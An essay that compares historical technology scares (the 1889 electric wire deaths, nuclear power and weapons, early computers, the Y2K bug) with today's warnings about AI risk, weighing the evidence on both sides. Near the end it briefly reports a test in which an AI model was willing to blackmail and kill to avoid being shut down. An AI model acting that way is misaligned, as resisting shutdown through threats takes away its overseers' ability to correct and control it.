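By the late 1880s, poles in Manhattan carried telegraph, telephone and alarm wires beside lines of up to 6,000 volts that powered arc lamps, the very bright street lights of the time. One electrician thought the insulation was about as good as a rag dipped in molasses. Chicago and most European cities made companies bury high-voltage lines. New York State had passed a law requiring this too, but the companies fought it in court, and the Brush Electric Company threatened to leave the city, according to the City University of New York.

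On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed the lineman Charles Erdmann. Three days later John Feeks, who worked for Western Union, died on the wires above a lunchtime crowd, and his body hung for more than an hour with flames coming from his mouth. The New York Herald's headline was "Roasted On a Wire Gridiron". The mayor, Hugh Grant, ordered the companies to shut off their high-voltage arc lights and repair the wires, according to History News Network. The courts stopped granting the companies injunctions, and over the next few years the poles came down and thousands of wires went underground.

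The best figures for deaths from electric lighting come from Harold P. Brown, who had a motive to inflate them. In a letter to Thomas Edison dated 22 October 1889, he counted 10 deaths across the country in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He thought he had heard of little more than half of the actual total. The list he enclosed names six people killed in New York in about five weeks. Victims elsewhere included a clerk on a pavement in Houston and a child in Wichita killed by a dangling wire.

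Newspapers played up these deaths. On 15 October the Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts paper, reported that electric light wires were killing two or three men a week. Brown's list for that summer and autumn averages about one a week, or two if he really had missed nearly half, so the paper exaggerated, but not wildly. On the day Feeks died, Joseph Clarke, editor of the Morning Journal, wrote to Edison that he had watched it happen and would send a man round for a statement. He told Edison that the public wanted "a strong word from a strong man".

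Some people at the time thought the alarm over electric wires was absurd. In an 1888 talk quoted by Today in Science History, the speaker complained that reporters wrote up every death by wire "in the finest style" but gave people killed by horse-cars only a line of small print. Vehicles had killed about 25 people in New York that year and badly hurt more than 130. The comparison was fair for 1888, but the wires were new and spreading, so the speaker's figures could not be used to predict how many people they would kill once every street had them.

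### Edison, Westinghouse and the wrong remedy

Edison had a business reason to stress the danger. His company sold direct current at about 110 volts, and each of his power stations could serve customers only within about a mile. His rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, whose voltage can be raised for long-distance transmission and lowered for customers, so a single station could supply a much larger area. Brown campaigned against alternating current and killed dogs with it in public to show its danger. He denied working for Edison, but in August 1889 the New York Sun printed letters stolen from his office showing that he had taken $5,000 from Edison's company to buy Westinghouse generators for the first electric chair.

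Brown's death counts need to be read with caution for the same reason. When he blamed Westinghouse's systems for 30 deaths, the trade magazine Electrical Engineer investigated and could attribute at most two to them. In another letter to Edison, in November 1889, Brown claimed that alternating current had killed 40 people, 11 of them in the previous three months.

In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in The North American Review that same month, Edison cited nearly a hundred deaths and denied being an alarmist. He argued that the authorities had made steam boilers safe by limiting their pressure and should limit voltage in the same way. He wanted to ban alternating current altogether. He also said that burying the wires would make things worse, because damp and gas would rot the insulation and the current would reach people through manholes, telephones and the lamps in their houses.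 Westinghouse replied in the same magazine, and The New York Times reviewed the two articles together on 1 December. The Westinghouse Legacy's *Electric Lighting Can Be Made Safe* reproduces that page.

Edison was right that high-voltage wires killed people and that insulation decays. But cities buried the cables, engineers learned to protect them, and alternating current became the standard. The deaths were real, but his financial interest probably explains why his remedy would have put his competitors out of business. Similarly, Andreessen's suspicion that AI companies want regulation to shut out rivals is worth taking seriously when judging the rules they ask for, though it has very little bearing on whether the danger exists.

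Insurers also did much to make electricity safer. They cared mostly about fires, which cost them money even when nobody died. In 1893 they had an engineer, William Merrill, examine the wiring at the Chicago world's fair, and the following year he opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested insulation, fittings and appliances and published the results, so that insurers and builders could tell good equipment from bad. By the mid-1890s, American electricians were using five different safety codes. Insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies agreed on a single one, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, about seventeen years after arc lamps first lit Broadway.

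Columnists who cite the fear of electricity rarely mention the dead linemen or the electrical code. Andreessen, for example, opens his list of moral panics with electric lighting and leaves out both. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a panel at The New York Times's DealBook Summit that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point". There is little sign that electricity was, and Palladium's essayist found no popular fear of that kind. New Yorkers feared that a wire would fall on them. Pande is right that nobody now wishes electricity away, but it now comes through buried or well-insulated cables, with fuses, and an inspector has usually checked the wiring.

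Lurid headlines and rivals stirred up the electricity panic of 1889, but the danger was real, because the wires were already killing people. Sullivan (1995) calls it a panic in *Fearing electricity* and adds that most New Yorkers, though frightened, found it impossible to give up electricity. The alarm led to safer wires and did not stop the spread of electric light, which counts against the assumption that taking a danger seriously means losing the technology.

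### The harm that fear of nuclear power did

Opponents of AI regulation have a much better example in nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen attacked the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He claimed that its inventors meant it to stop the spread of civilian nuclear power, and he called this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime".

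Strong evidence supports this complaint. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, has compared energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Coal kills about 24.6 people per terawatt-hour, nearly all through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03. Her nuclear figure includes about 430 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and about 2,300 from the evacuation after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

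People who distrust nuclear power usually object to the Chernobyl figure, because most of the deaths attributed to the accident are cancers that doctors can't tell apart from ordinary ones. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the affected governments, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the accident. The TORCH report, which a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned in 2006, put the worldwide toll at up to 60,000. Either estimate can replace Ritchie's Chernobyl figure while her Fukushima deaths and the roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours that reactors had generated by 2021 stay the same.

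| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Coal deaths for each nuclear death |
|---|---|---|
| About 430 (Ritchie) | 0.03 | About 870 |
| 4,000 (Chernobyl Forum) | 0.07 | About 380 |
| 60,000 (TORCH, highest) | 0.64 | About 38 |

Coal is far more dangerous than nuclear power even on the worst credible estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, so replacing a reactor with a coal plant would kill people.

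The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had saved about 1.84 million lives between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels, and they attributed about 4,900 deaths to nuclear power itself. The estimate assumes that, without reactors, utilities would have burned coal for nearly all of that electricity. The number would be lower if some countries had used more gas or less power instead, but only an enormous drop would change the conclusion that nuclear power saved more lives than it took. The estimate covers the reactors that countries built, so it leaves out the harm done by fear, which comes from reactors they did not build or closed early and is harder to count.

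Germany comes closest to an experiment in giving up nuclear power. After Fukushima, its government closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest, the last of which shut in April 2023. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate how plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost about 12 billion dollars a year in total. Even the largest estimates they could find of the savings on accidents and nuclear waste were much smaller.

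The deaths are a model's estimate and nobody can name the victims, which is also why Germany's nuclear phase-out was popular. The public saw the reactor buildings explode at Fukushima, whereas a pensioner who dies of heart disease in a winter with bad air doesn't make the news. The speaker in 1888 made the same complaint about horse-cars, and in the German case it was justified.

A columnist who wants to apply this to AI would also need to show what people would lose through delay. Caution over nuclear power led to deaths because the alternative was coal, which was already in daily use and known to kill people. The harm from caution over AI would depend on what the delayed systems would have done, such as finding a drug some years sooner. That harm could be large, and writers concerned about AI risk often pass over it, but nobody has measured it the way Jarvis and his colleagues measured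 the harm in Germany.

### What the rules contributed

Nuclear power had serious accidents despite regulation. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of a reactor core melted, though studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The explosion and fire at Chernobyl killed about thirty workers and firemen within a few months, and the Soviet authorities eventually moved some 350,000 people. At Fukushima the radiation killed few people or none, and many of those who died in the evacuation were elderly patients from hospitals and care homes. Death counts also leave out the cost of compensation and clean-up, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 at 21.5 trillion yen, about 190 billion dollars at the time.

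The safety regime was expensive too. Jack Devanney, an engineer who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, mainly blames the rule that operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". If a company finds a way to build more cheaply, the regulator can decide that it can now afford more protection, and the saving disappears. In his view, the rule makes a cheap reactor impossible, however safe it is. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed part of the rise in American plant costs to safety requirements, but also found that falling productivity on building sites and the cost of engineers and supervisors contributed.

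The harder dispute is over how much of the good safety record is due to these rules. If most of it is, a columnist can't cite the safety of reactors as proof that the fear was foolish, because the fear led to the rules that produced most of that safety. If very little of it is, Devanney and Andreessen are right that the public paid a great deal for nothing.

Comparing Three Mile Island with Chernobyl partly supports the first answer. The American reactor stood inside a containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete, which held nearly all the radioactive material when the core melted. The Chernobyl reactor had no such shell, and its design made it unstable at low power, a fault that American regulators would not have accepted. The Three Mile Island accident also frightened the American industry into setting up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and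 emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the following years.

But the containment building at Three Mile Island was built before the accident and the most expensive tightening of the rules. The comparison is good evidence for the basic requirements of the 1960s but weak evidence for the many that regulators added later. It seems likely that cheaper rules could have kept most of the safety, though there is no way to test how much cheaper they could have been.

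Both sides of the AI debate can draw on the history of nuclear power. It shows that a society can spend heavily to reduce one risk and thereby increase a larger one, but it doesn't show that the industry would have done as well without rules. Few people who know the history claim that it would have.

### Nuclear weapons and "cosmic alarmism"

Columnists often write of "nuclear" fears without separating power stations from bombs, which lets them combine the most extreme prediction with the most reassuring outcome. People who predicted the end of the world were almost always talking about nuclear war, and nobody with any standing thought a civilian reactor would cause it. The decades of operation with few deaths are the record of reactors, whereas nuclear weapons, if used, would still do what people feared in 1960.

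John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, makes the most thorough recent argument about war. He has maintained for decades that people exaggerate the nuclear danger. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), posted on 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned, treats the 10 per cent figure as the latest in a century of extravagant forecasts. Mueller starts with Baldwin's warning about the next war. He then cites H.G. Wells, who thought after the Second World War that the end of everything we call life was close and unavoidable, and Joseph Grew, an American diplomat who considered war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in the world. The historian Arnold Toynbee expected wars to go on getting bigger. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and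 that nothing could prevent it.

None of it happened. The Cold War ended, Germany reunited and the Soviet army left eastern Europe "with scarcely a shot being fired", as Mueller puts it. He thinks the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China, terrorism and finally AI.

This list is better than most. Its forecasts are about mass death and come from serious people, though several of them were too certain. Morgenthau's certainty in particular can't be defended. *Don't Pause AI Research*, a 2023 column in Reason, adds a forecast by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who told Playboy in 1963 that the odds were "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. The column concludes that readers should take fears about AI with a grain of salt.

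Mueller has noticed that the new forecasters are harder to prove wrong, because if everyone is alive in ten years, they can claim to have been 90 per cent right. Likelihood ratios support his point. Somebody who believed Russell gave humanity a 25 per cent chance of reaching 2000, while somebody who put the risk at 1 per cent gave it a 99 per cent chance. Survival was about four times as probable on the second view, so it counted heavily against Russell. If Hubinger puts the risk by 2036 at 10 per cent, survival is only 1.1 times as probable for an opponent who puts it at 1 per cent, so the decade could pass without catastrophe and hardly change anyone's mind.

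Even an honest forecast of an unlikely disaster can't be disproved just because the disaster doesn't happen. A surveyor's view that a house has a one in ten chance of flooding has the same problem. This is a nuisance for the rest of us, and the remedy is to ask forecasters what they expect to see before the disaster and judge them on those predictions.

Mueller also calls the international system that Morgenthau despaired of "quite stable", but the historical record supports this claim less well. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the London think tank Chatham House, describes thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when somebody came close to using nuclear weapons. Some of them happened near the dates on Mueller's list, which is awkward for his claim.

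- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost touch with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account the captain ordered his men to ready it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, helped to talk him out of it.
- On 9 November 1979, the year of Morgenthau's forecast, a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the screens showed a full Soviet attack. The following June a faulty chip worth 46 cents produced more phantom missiles.
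- On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight on high clouds.
- On 25 January 1995, after the Cold War had ended, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin the case that holds the launch controls.

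Historians disagree about how close some of these incidents came to war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and in 1979 American officers checked other radars within minutes and found no missiles. Someone who agrees with Mueller can reasonably argue that the checks worked every time and that this shows the system was stable.

But the same record would be quite likely even if the checks were poor. If each of the thirteen episodes had a 5 per cent chance of ending in a launch, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.95 to the thirteenth power, or about 51 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would still be about 25 per cent. So the absence of a nuclear war is decent evidence against Morgenthau's view that one was inevitable, but weak evidence against the view that we were lucky. The Hinternet's essayist compares living under these weapons to a hostage crisis that has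 lasted eighty years, and surviving such a crisis so far does not show that the danger was small.

People also acted on the fear. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline within a year of the missile crisis. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has around 12,000 now. Mueller approves of a New York Times editorial which argued that human society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". He offers this as a reason for calm, but the restraint depends on society deciding to act, and the people who help it decide are usually the ones he calls alarmists.

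### Checking a danger before it happens

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security Newswire in September 2026, describes how physicists on what became the Manhattan Project examined a possible cause of extinction in advance. In 1942, they considered whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction would not release energy faster than the air could lose it. The article calls for the same discipline in assessing AI, including Amodei's warning in September that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

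Another complaint is that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable. The arithmetic supports this. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as Germany's nuclear phase-out caused in seven years, on the estimate by Jarvis and his co-writers. A one in a thousand chance amounts to 8 million. Whether a precaution is worth the sacrifice therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows how to calculate, and on how much the precaution would lower it.

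Hans Bethe could calculate the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because he knew the physics involved. But in March 1954, bomb designers expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that year. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, compares the two calculations and concludes that one success in two is not reliable enough to stake the future on.

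Nearly everything that made electricity and nuclear power safer came from correcting survivable mistakes, such as the one at Bikini. Wires killed people one at a time, in public, and anyone could see which wire was responsible. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor, but the industry survived and could reform. Even the near-launches exposed faults that officers could repair, such as the link that let a training exercise appear on live screens. Anyone who argues from these cases to AI is assuming that its first harms will also be small enough to learn from, which the history of electricity and nuclear power can't show.

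People don't always learn quickly from small harms either. New York already had a law requiring companies to bury their wires when the blizzard of March 1888 brought down poles across the city and left live wires in the snow. That week the New York Tribune told the companies it was "high time to have done with tricks and subterfuges", according to the CUNY history. They kept fighting in court for another nineteen months, until Feeks died in front of a crowd.

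## Computers and the Year 2000 bug

Unlike electricity, which had killed people before it frightened them, computers caused fear when only a few existed and none had hurt anyone. People first feared that computers would take control, and half a century later that they would all fail on the same night. Columnists cite both episodes against the warnings about AI, but only the second has a result that anyone can check.

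### The machines that would take control

Newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computer "the controlled monster" and warned that it might become "the monster in control", according to a TechCentral.ie column that doesn't name the papers. The computers of that decade did arithmetic and could not have taken control of anyone, so sceptics can fairly say that newspapers will print alarming stories about thinking machines even when none exist.

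Specialists gave more careful warnings. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk in May 1951, Turing said that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that even if people kept it under control by switching off the power at the right moments, they would feel humbled as a species. He contrasted this danger with the one from pigs and rats, which he said people don't worry about because these animals have lived alongside humans for so long without getting much cleverer. He called the danger from machines "much closer" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The columnist at TechCentral.ie misreads the contrast, saying that Turing laughed the idea off by comparing it to the indignity of losing out to a pig or a rat.

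Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, predicted in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that automatic factories would cause unemployment that made the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He guessed that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use. The forecast failed, as American unemployment was about 5 per cent twenty years later. In 1960 he warned in the journal *Science* that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He gave no date for this danger, which is the same one that Bostrom's paper clip story described decades later.

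Sceptics count Turing and Wiener among the failed prophets because 75 years have passed and no machine has taken control. Writers concerned about AI risk reply that the two men made the same forecast as today's and gave no date for it, which is true of Turing's talk and Wiener's later warning.

But that reply weakens the case of the people who make it, because if today's warning is the same as Turing's, repeating it in 2026 adds no new evidence. The essayist in Prospect finds it odd that Coxon's and Hubinger's claims caused such a stir when others had been making them for years. People who predicted when thinking machines would arrive also have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985, anyone who had believed him had good reason to distrust the next such prediction.

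Turing's remark about pigs suggests that whether a possible rival's abilities are changing is a fairer test than counting the years. People can relax about a rival whose abilities have stayed the same for centuries, but computers' abilities have grown since 1951.

### How two missing digits broke a calculation

From the 1960s, programmers commonly stored a year as two digits, so that 1975 became 75. This saved space on 80-column punched cards and in computer storage, which was very expensive, and few programmers expected their programs to last until 2000. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had been proud of the space he saved. The software engineer Martyn Thomas quotes this testimony in *What Really Happened in Y2K* (2017), a lecture at Gresham College in London.

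Two-digit years did no harm while every date fell in the same century. In 1999, a payroll program could calculate the age of a child born in 1995 as 99 − 95 = 4. In 2000, the same subtraction gave 00 − 95 = −95, and a program that ignored the minus sign would make the child 95 years old. Something like this happened at the German Opera in Berlin, where the payroll software put such a child's age at 95 and denied the parents a family subsidy.

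Comparisons failed too, because 00 comes before 99. A credit card that expired in 2000 could look a century out of date. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day, for a film that appeared to have been out for 100 years. Capers Jones, a former IBM manager, says in Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history* that IBM knew of the fault early, but that he paid it little attention until the 1990s because software had other date problems.

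Programmers had two main ways to repair a program. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive because they also had to change every connected system. Or they could leave the data alone and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. The rule was cheaper, but it only postponed the fault until dates ran past 2019.

Either way, engineers could check the result by setting a computer's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watching what happened. When this was tried on the systems for the Millennium Dome in London, the errors scrolled off the screen too fast for anyone to read.

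### What people expected

The most frightening forecasts concerned embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, pumps, vehicles and factory equipment. Nobody knew how many tracked the date or what would happen when the date went wrong. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin describes a fringe who expected "The End Of The World As We Know It", or TEOTWAWKI. Some, such as the Christian fundamentalist writer Gary North, also predicted a religious apocalypse. More respectable forecasters expected severe economic damage. The Forrester Research Group predicted serious failures in the critical systems of 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT.

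Official forecasts grew milder as test results came in. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, or one chip in 100,000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). According to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the same committee told Americans in March 1999 to expect "a bump in the road", with the worst effects abroad. From September, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices with World Bank funding, was predicting few serious disruptions, if any.

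Australia's Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat from the Year 2000 bug was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Some people did stockpile goods, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, but there was no general panic.

### What it cost and what went wrong

Nobody knows how much the world spent on the Year 2000 bug. The Senate Special Committee put the American total at about $100 billion, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. Martyn Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor. The Guardian Weekly gives a figure of more than $560 billion. Australia's official estimate was 12 billion Australian dollars, which Quiggin suspects is too high.

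On 1 January 2000 hundreds of things went wrong, nearly all of them small. Martyn Thomas lists failures of cash machines, bus ticket machines, 800 slot machines at a Delaware racetrack and the heating in about 900 South Korean homes. He also reports 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Pentagon could not process intelligence from its satellites for two and a half hours because of a botched repair.

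The full number of failures is uncertain because organisations had no reason to advertise them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could hide a faulty invoice system out of embarrassment, but they could hardly hide a national blackout.

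In the most serious failure on Martyn Thomas's list, a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth from January 2000, after working perfectly for a decade. More than 150 women got wrong test results for Down's syndrome, and the system classified high-risk women as needing no further tests. The hospitals learned of the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

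### Whether the money was wasted

Quiggin accepts that the fault existed but objects to the decision to look for it nearly everywhere. He thinks organisations should have repaired in advance only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest when errors appeared, as they do with other software faults. He calls this "fix on failure".

His main evidence is that people who prepared little also had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem. The American and Australian governments advised their citizens not to travel to some of these places and planned to withdraw embassy staff. Yet Europe had no serious failures at midnight, and unprepared schools and small businesses reopened as usual. The people who took the danger most seriously had predicted otherwise, and the Senate Special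 Committee itself admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

Quiggin also thinks the answer was available in time. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since he knew of no failure in a critical system during 1999, his best estimate of such failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

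The inference is good for payrolls and accounts, which look ahead, but weaker for a clock in a power station, which doesn't have to handle the year 2000 until it arrives. Quiggin argues separately that a sensible designer would not let such a device depend on a date that is lost whenever somebody changes the battery. Test results mostly support him. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found a date function in 83, of which 4 per cent, or about three, had a fault. But when a Swedish utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 in a 1998 test, they didn't recognise the date and shut down the reactor.

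Engineers who did the work instead credit the repairs for the quiet night. Martyn Thomas says they had already corrected thousands of errors, including one that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing and others that could have disabled ships' steering. He thinks the late starters benefited from everyone else's efforts, because suppliers had corrected software that Italian firms also used and good tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents.

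Quiggin replies that this doesn't fit the official account, in which organisations had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He adds that if late starters could use others' results, Australia could have done so too. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but some countries had to do the work first, and those most dependent on computers had the most to lose by waiting.

It also matters how much the "countries that did little" actually did. The Cooperation Center compared countries' spending using telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems each had.

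| Country | Estimated Y2K spending (1999) | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | About $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy spent half as much per line as the United States. The gap would be wider over the whole decade, because American firms started years earlier. Based on the Senate committee's total of $100 billion, the United States spent about $580 per line. Italy is therefore evidence that a country could get through on perhaps a sixth of the American effort, but not that it could have got through without any effort.

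Both sides had a stake in the question. Martyn Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K services, and the Senate committee and the Cooperation Center were judging programmes they had promoted. Quiggin had said publicly in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems.

He also explains why sensible organisations might overspend. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for being right and might face a lawsuit for being wrong, particularly in the United States. Recommending that everything be checked carried no risk, because if no trouble came, the manager could credit the checks. In *Y2K*, a retrospective on his blog, Quiggin says almost nobody has changed sides in 25 years. He blames the lack of any serious study of costs and benefits, and says the question will never be resolved.

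The software engineers who answered him there had found real faults in medical laboratories and other large systems. He agreed that the repairs to those systems were a success, and the engineers agreed that there had been overkill elsewhere. He remembered a government body with no date-dependent systems whose instructions even included checking the microwave ovens. Most likely, repairs to large, old and critical systems were worth the money and much of the rest was not.

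### The preparedness paradox

A danger that people successfully prevent looks afterwards as if it had never been real, which is known as the preparedness paradox. The quiet New Year's Day of 2000 in Britain and America is therefore very weak evidence about whether the bug was dangerous, because people who trusted the repairs and people who thought the bug trivial both expected it. It counted only against those who had said that the repairs would come too late.

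People can also use the paradox to defend a useless precaution, because harm would also be absent if the danger had never been real. Anyone who defends a precaution by pointing out that nothing happened needs other evidence that something would have happened without it.

There are three kinds of such evidence for Y2K. The best comes from tests run before 2000, which showed directly what the bug would do to the systems tested. In 1997 the car company Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out.

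A second kind of evidence comes from people who took fewer precautions. Suppose poorly prepared countries had a 20% chance of escaping harm if the bug was dangerous and a 95% chance if it was mild. Their escape would then be nearly five times as likely if the bug was mild. These figures are invented, and the ratio shrinks if suppliers were quietly making repairs in those countries, but this is the strongest evidence on Quiggin's side.

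The third kind of evidence is the faults that engineers missed. They were working on millions of programs to a deadline, so they must have missed some, and if their repairs were preventing a catastrophe, a few of those faults should have had terrible effects. The hospital error was grave, but no one reported anything close to the collapse of a city's power or water supply. This suggests that the worst forecasts were exaggerated even for a world without repairs.

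All of this evidence became available because computers could fail one at a time and people could look at the results. Scientists could similarly measure the ozone layer before and after governments signed a treaty to protect it.

### Columns that rest on Y2K

Politicians and commentators used the bug to dismiss other warnings well before the current argument about AI. The Conservative MP Bernard Jenkin said that people would look back on worries over Brexit and wonder what the fuss had been about, "a bit like the millennium bug". ITPro's *The facts of the Y2K bug* objected that the comparison insulted the people who had fixed a real problem. Martyn Thomas complains that others use the bug in the same way against warnings about climate change.

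AI columns usually make the comparison only briefly. *AI: is the end nigh?* (The Critic, 2023) jokes that computers were once too stupid and are now too clever. Both fears, however, involve machines that follow incomplete instructions exactly. The Y2K programs did what programmers had told them to do, but the programmers had left out the century, and Bostrom's paper clip machine is just as literal. The main difference is the scale of the harm, since a payroll program with a bad instruction can only miscalculate the pay.

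Strom, writing for the American site Hot Air, puts Y2K in his title beside climate change and Covid. He opens by claiming that there is a lot of circumstantial evidence that somebody planned the AI panic and staged the incidents that set it off, though he concedes there is "no direct proof". Y2K is a poor precedent for a staged panic, because nobody planted the two-digit dates that caused the bug. Consultants did exaggerate the bug to sell their services, and some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, but companies could find the dates in their own code without relying on the consultants.

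Kenneth Smith's column *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026), which RealClear distributed in November, has the summary "The nation needs to modernize, but safely". That advice fits the Y2K record better than the word "scare" does. The Senate Special Committee listed a modernised technology base among the benefits of the repairs, and many companies learned for the first time what software they owned. If AI were the new Y2K, the lesson would be to pay for inspections and repairs before the deadline.

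A fourth writer, the statistician William Briggs, says in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy* that the replies he gets from worried readers are "like Y2K was infected by covid". He argues that AI is just computer models plugged into a wall, so people can unplug it. He points out that air traffic control and international payment systems have gone down before and people coped. That is reasonable evidence that society could survive switching off a computer system, much as it survived the Y2K faults. But people would have to know in time that they needed to switch it off, and the hospitals in 2000 did not.

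The strongest sceptical argument from Y2K appears in none of these columns. The alarm came from insiders as well as cranks, governments and auditors endorsed it, and the experts' early estimate for embedded chips was at least 2,000 times too high. The small minority of sceptics who said so in 1999 were largely right about Italy. The Y2K experts knew their technology, which is a reason for caution about deferring to Hinton or Hubinger on the basis of technical knowledge. But the Y2K experts also corrected themselves before the date, because they had something to test. The official forecast on New Year's Eve was for minor disruption, and it was accurate.

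### A known fault, a fixed date and a tested repair

Engineers working on Y2K knew what the fault was, when it would take effect and how to fix it. People working on AI risk know none of these things, and this doesn't consistently favour either side of the debate.

AI has no known fault like the Year 2000 bug, so the case for AI risk rests on an argument about how a more capable system would behave. This is a fair reason to give it less weight than a bug that anyone could find in a program's code. Tests of AI models have found some worrying behavior, and Briggs himself quotes an Anthropic executive who called it "massively concerning" that the company's Claude model was willing, in testing, to blackmail and kill to avoid being shut down. Such tests are the closest equivalent to setting a computer's clock forward to 2000. But the Chrysler engineers were testing the same machines that would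 be running in 2000, while AI laboratories can't yet test the more capable systems that people fear.

AI warnings give no fixed date, which makes precautions harder to organise and to end. Governments closed their Y2K offices within months of January 2000. A limit on AI development has no such end point, so its cost could keep growing, and sceptics can fairly ask its proponents what would persuade them to lift it.

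The strongest argument against taking comfort from Y2K is that there is no tested fix for the risks of AI. Hundreds of billions of dollars could fix the Y2K bug only because people knew how to write a four-digit date, and Hubinger says that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The same problem weakens the comparison for risk-concerned writers who cite Y2K as a disaster that money prevented.

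Quiggin's "fix on failure" would be a sound policy for most AI faults, as it was for most date faults. It works when a failure is small, somebody notices it, and people can fix it afterwards. A chatbot inventing a train timetable meets all three conditions. But the hospital error went unnoticed until it was too late for some of the women, and people would by definition be unable to fix a loss of human control over AI afterwards.

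The incentives have also changed. In the 1990s auditors and lawyers pushed companies towards too much caution, and a firm that left its dates unrepaired saved only the cost of the repair. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Some of the pressure that Quiggin blames for the overspending therefore now pushes companies towards less caution, although officials can still expect more blame for ignoring a warning about AI than for heeding a false one.

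## Overpopulation forecasts

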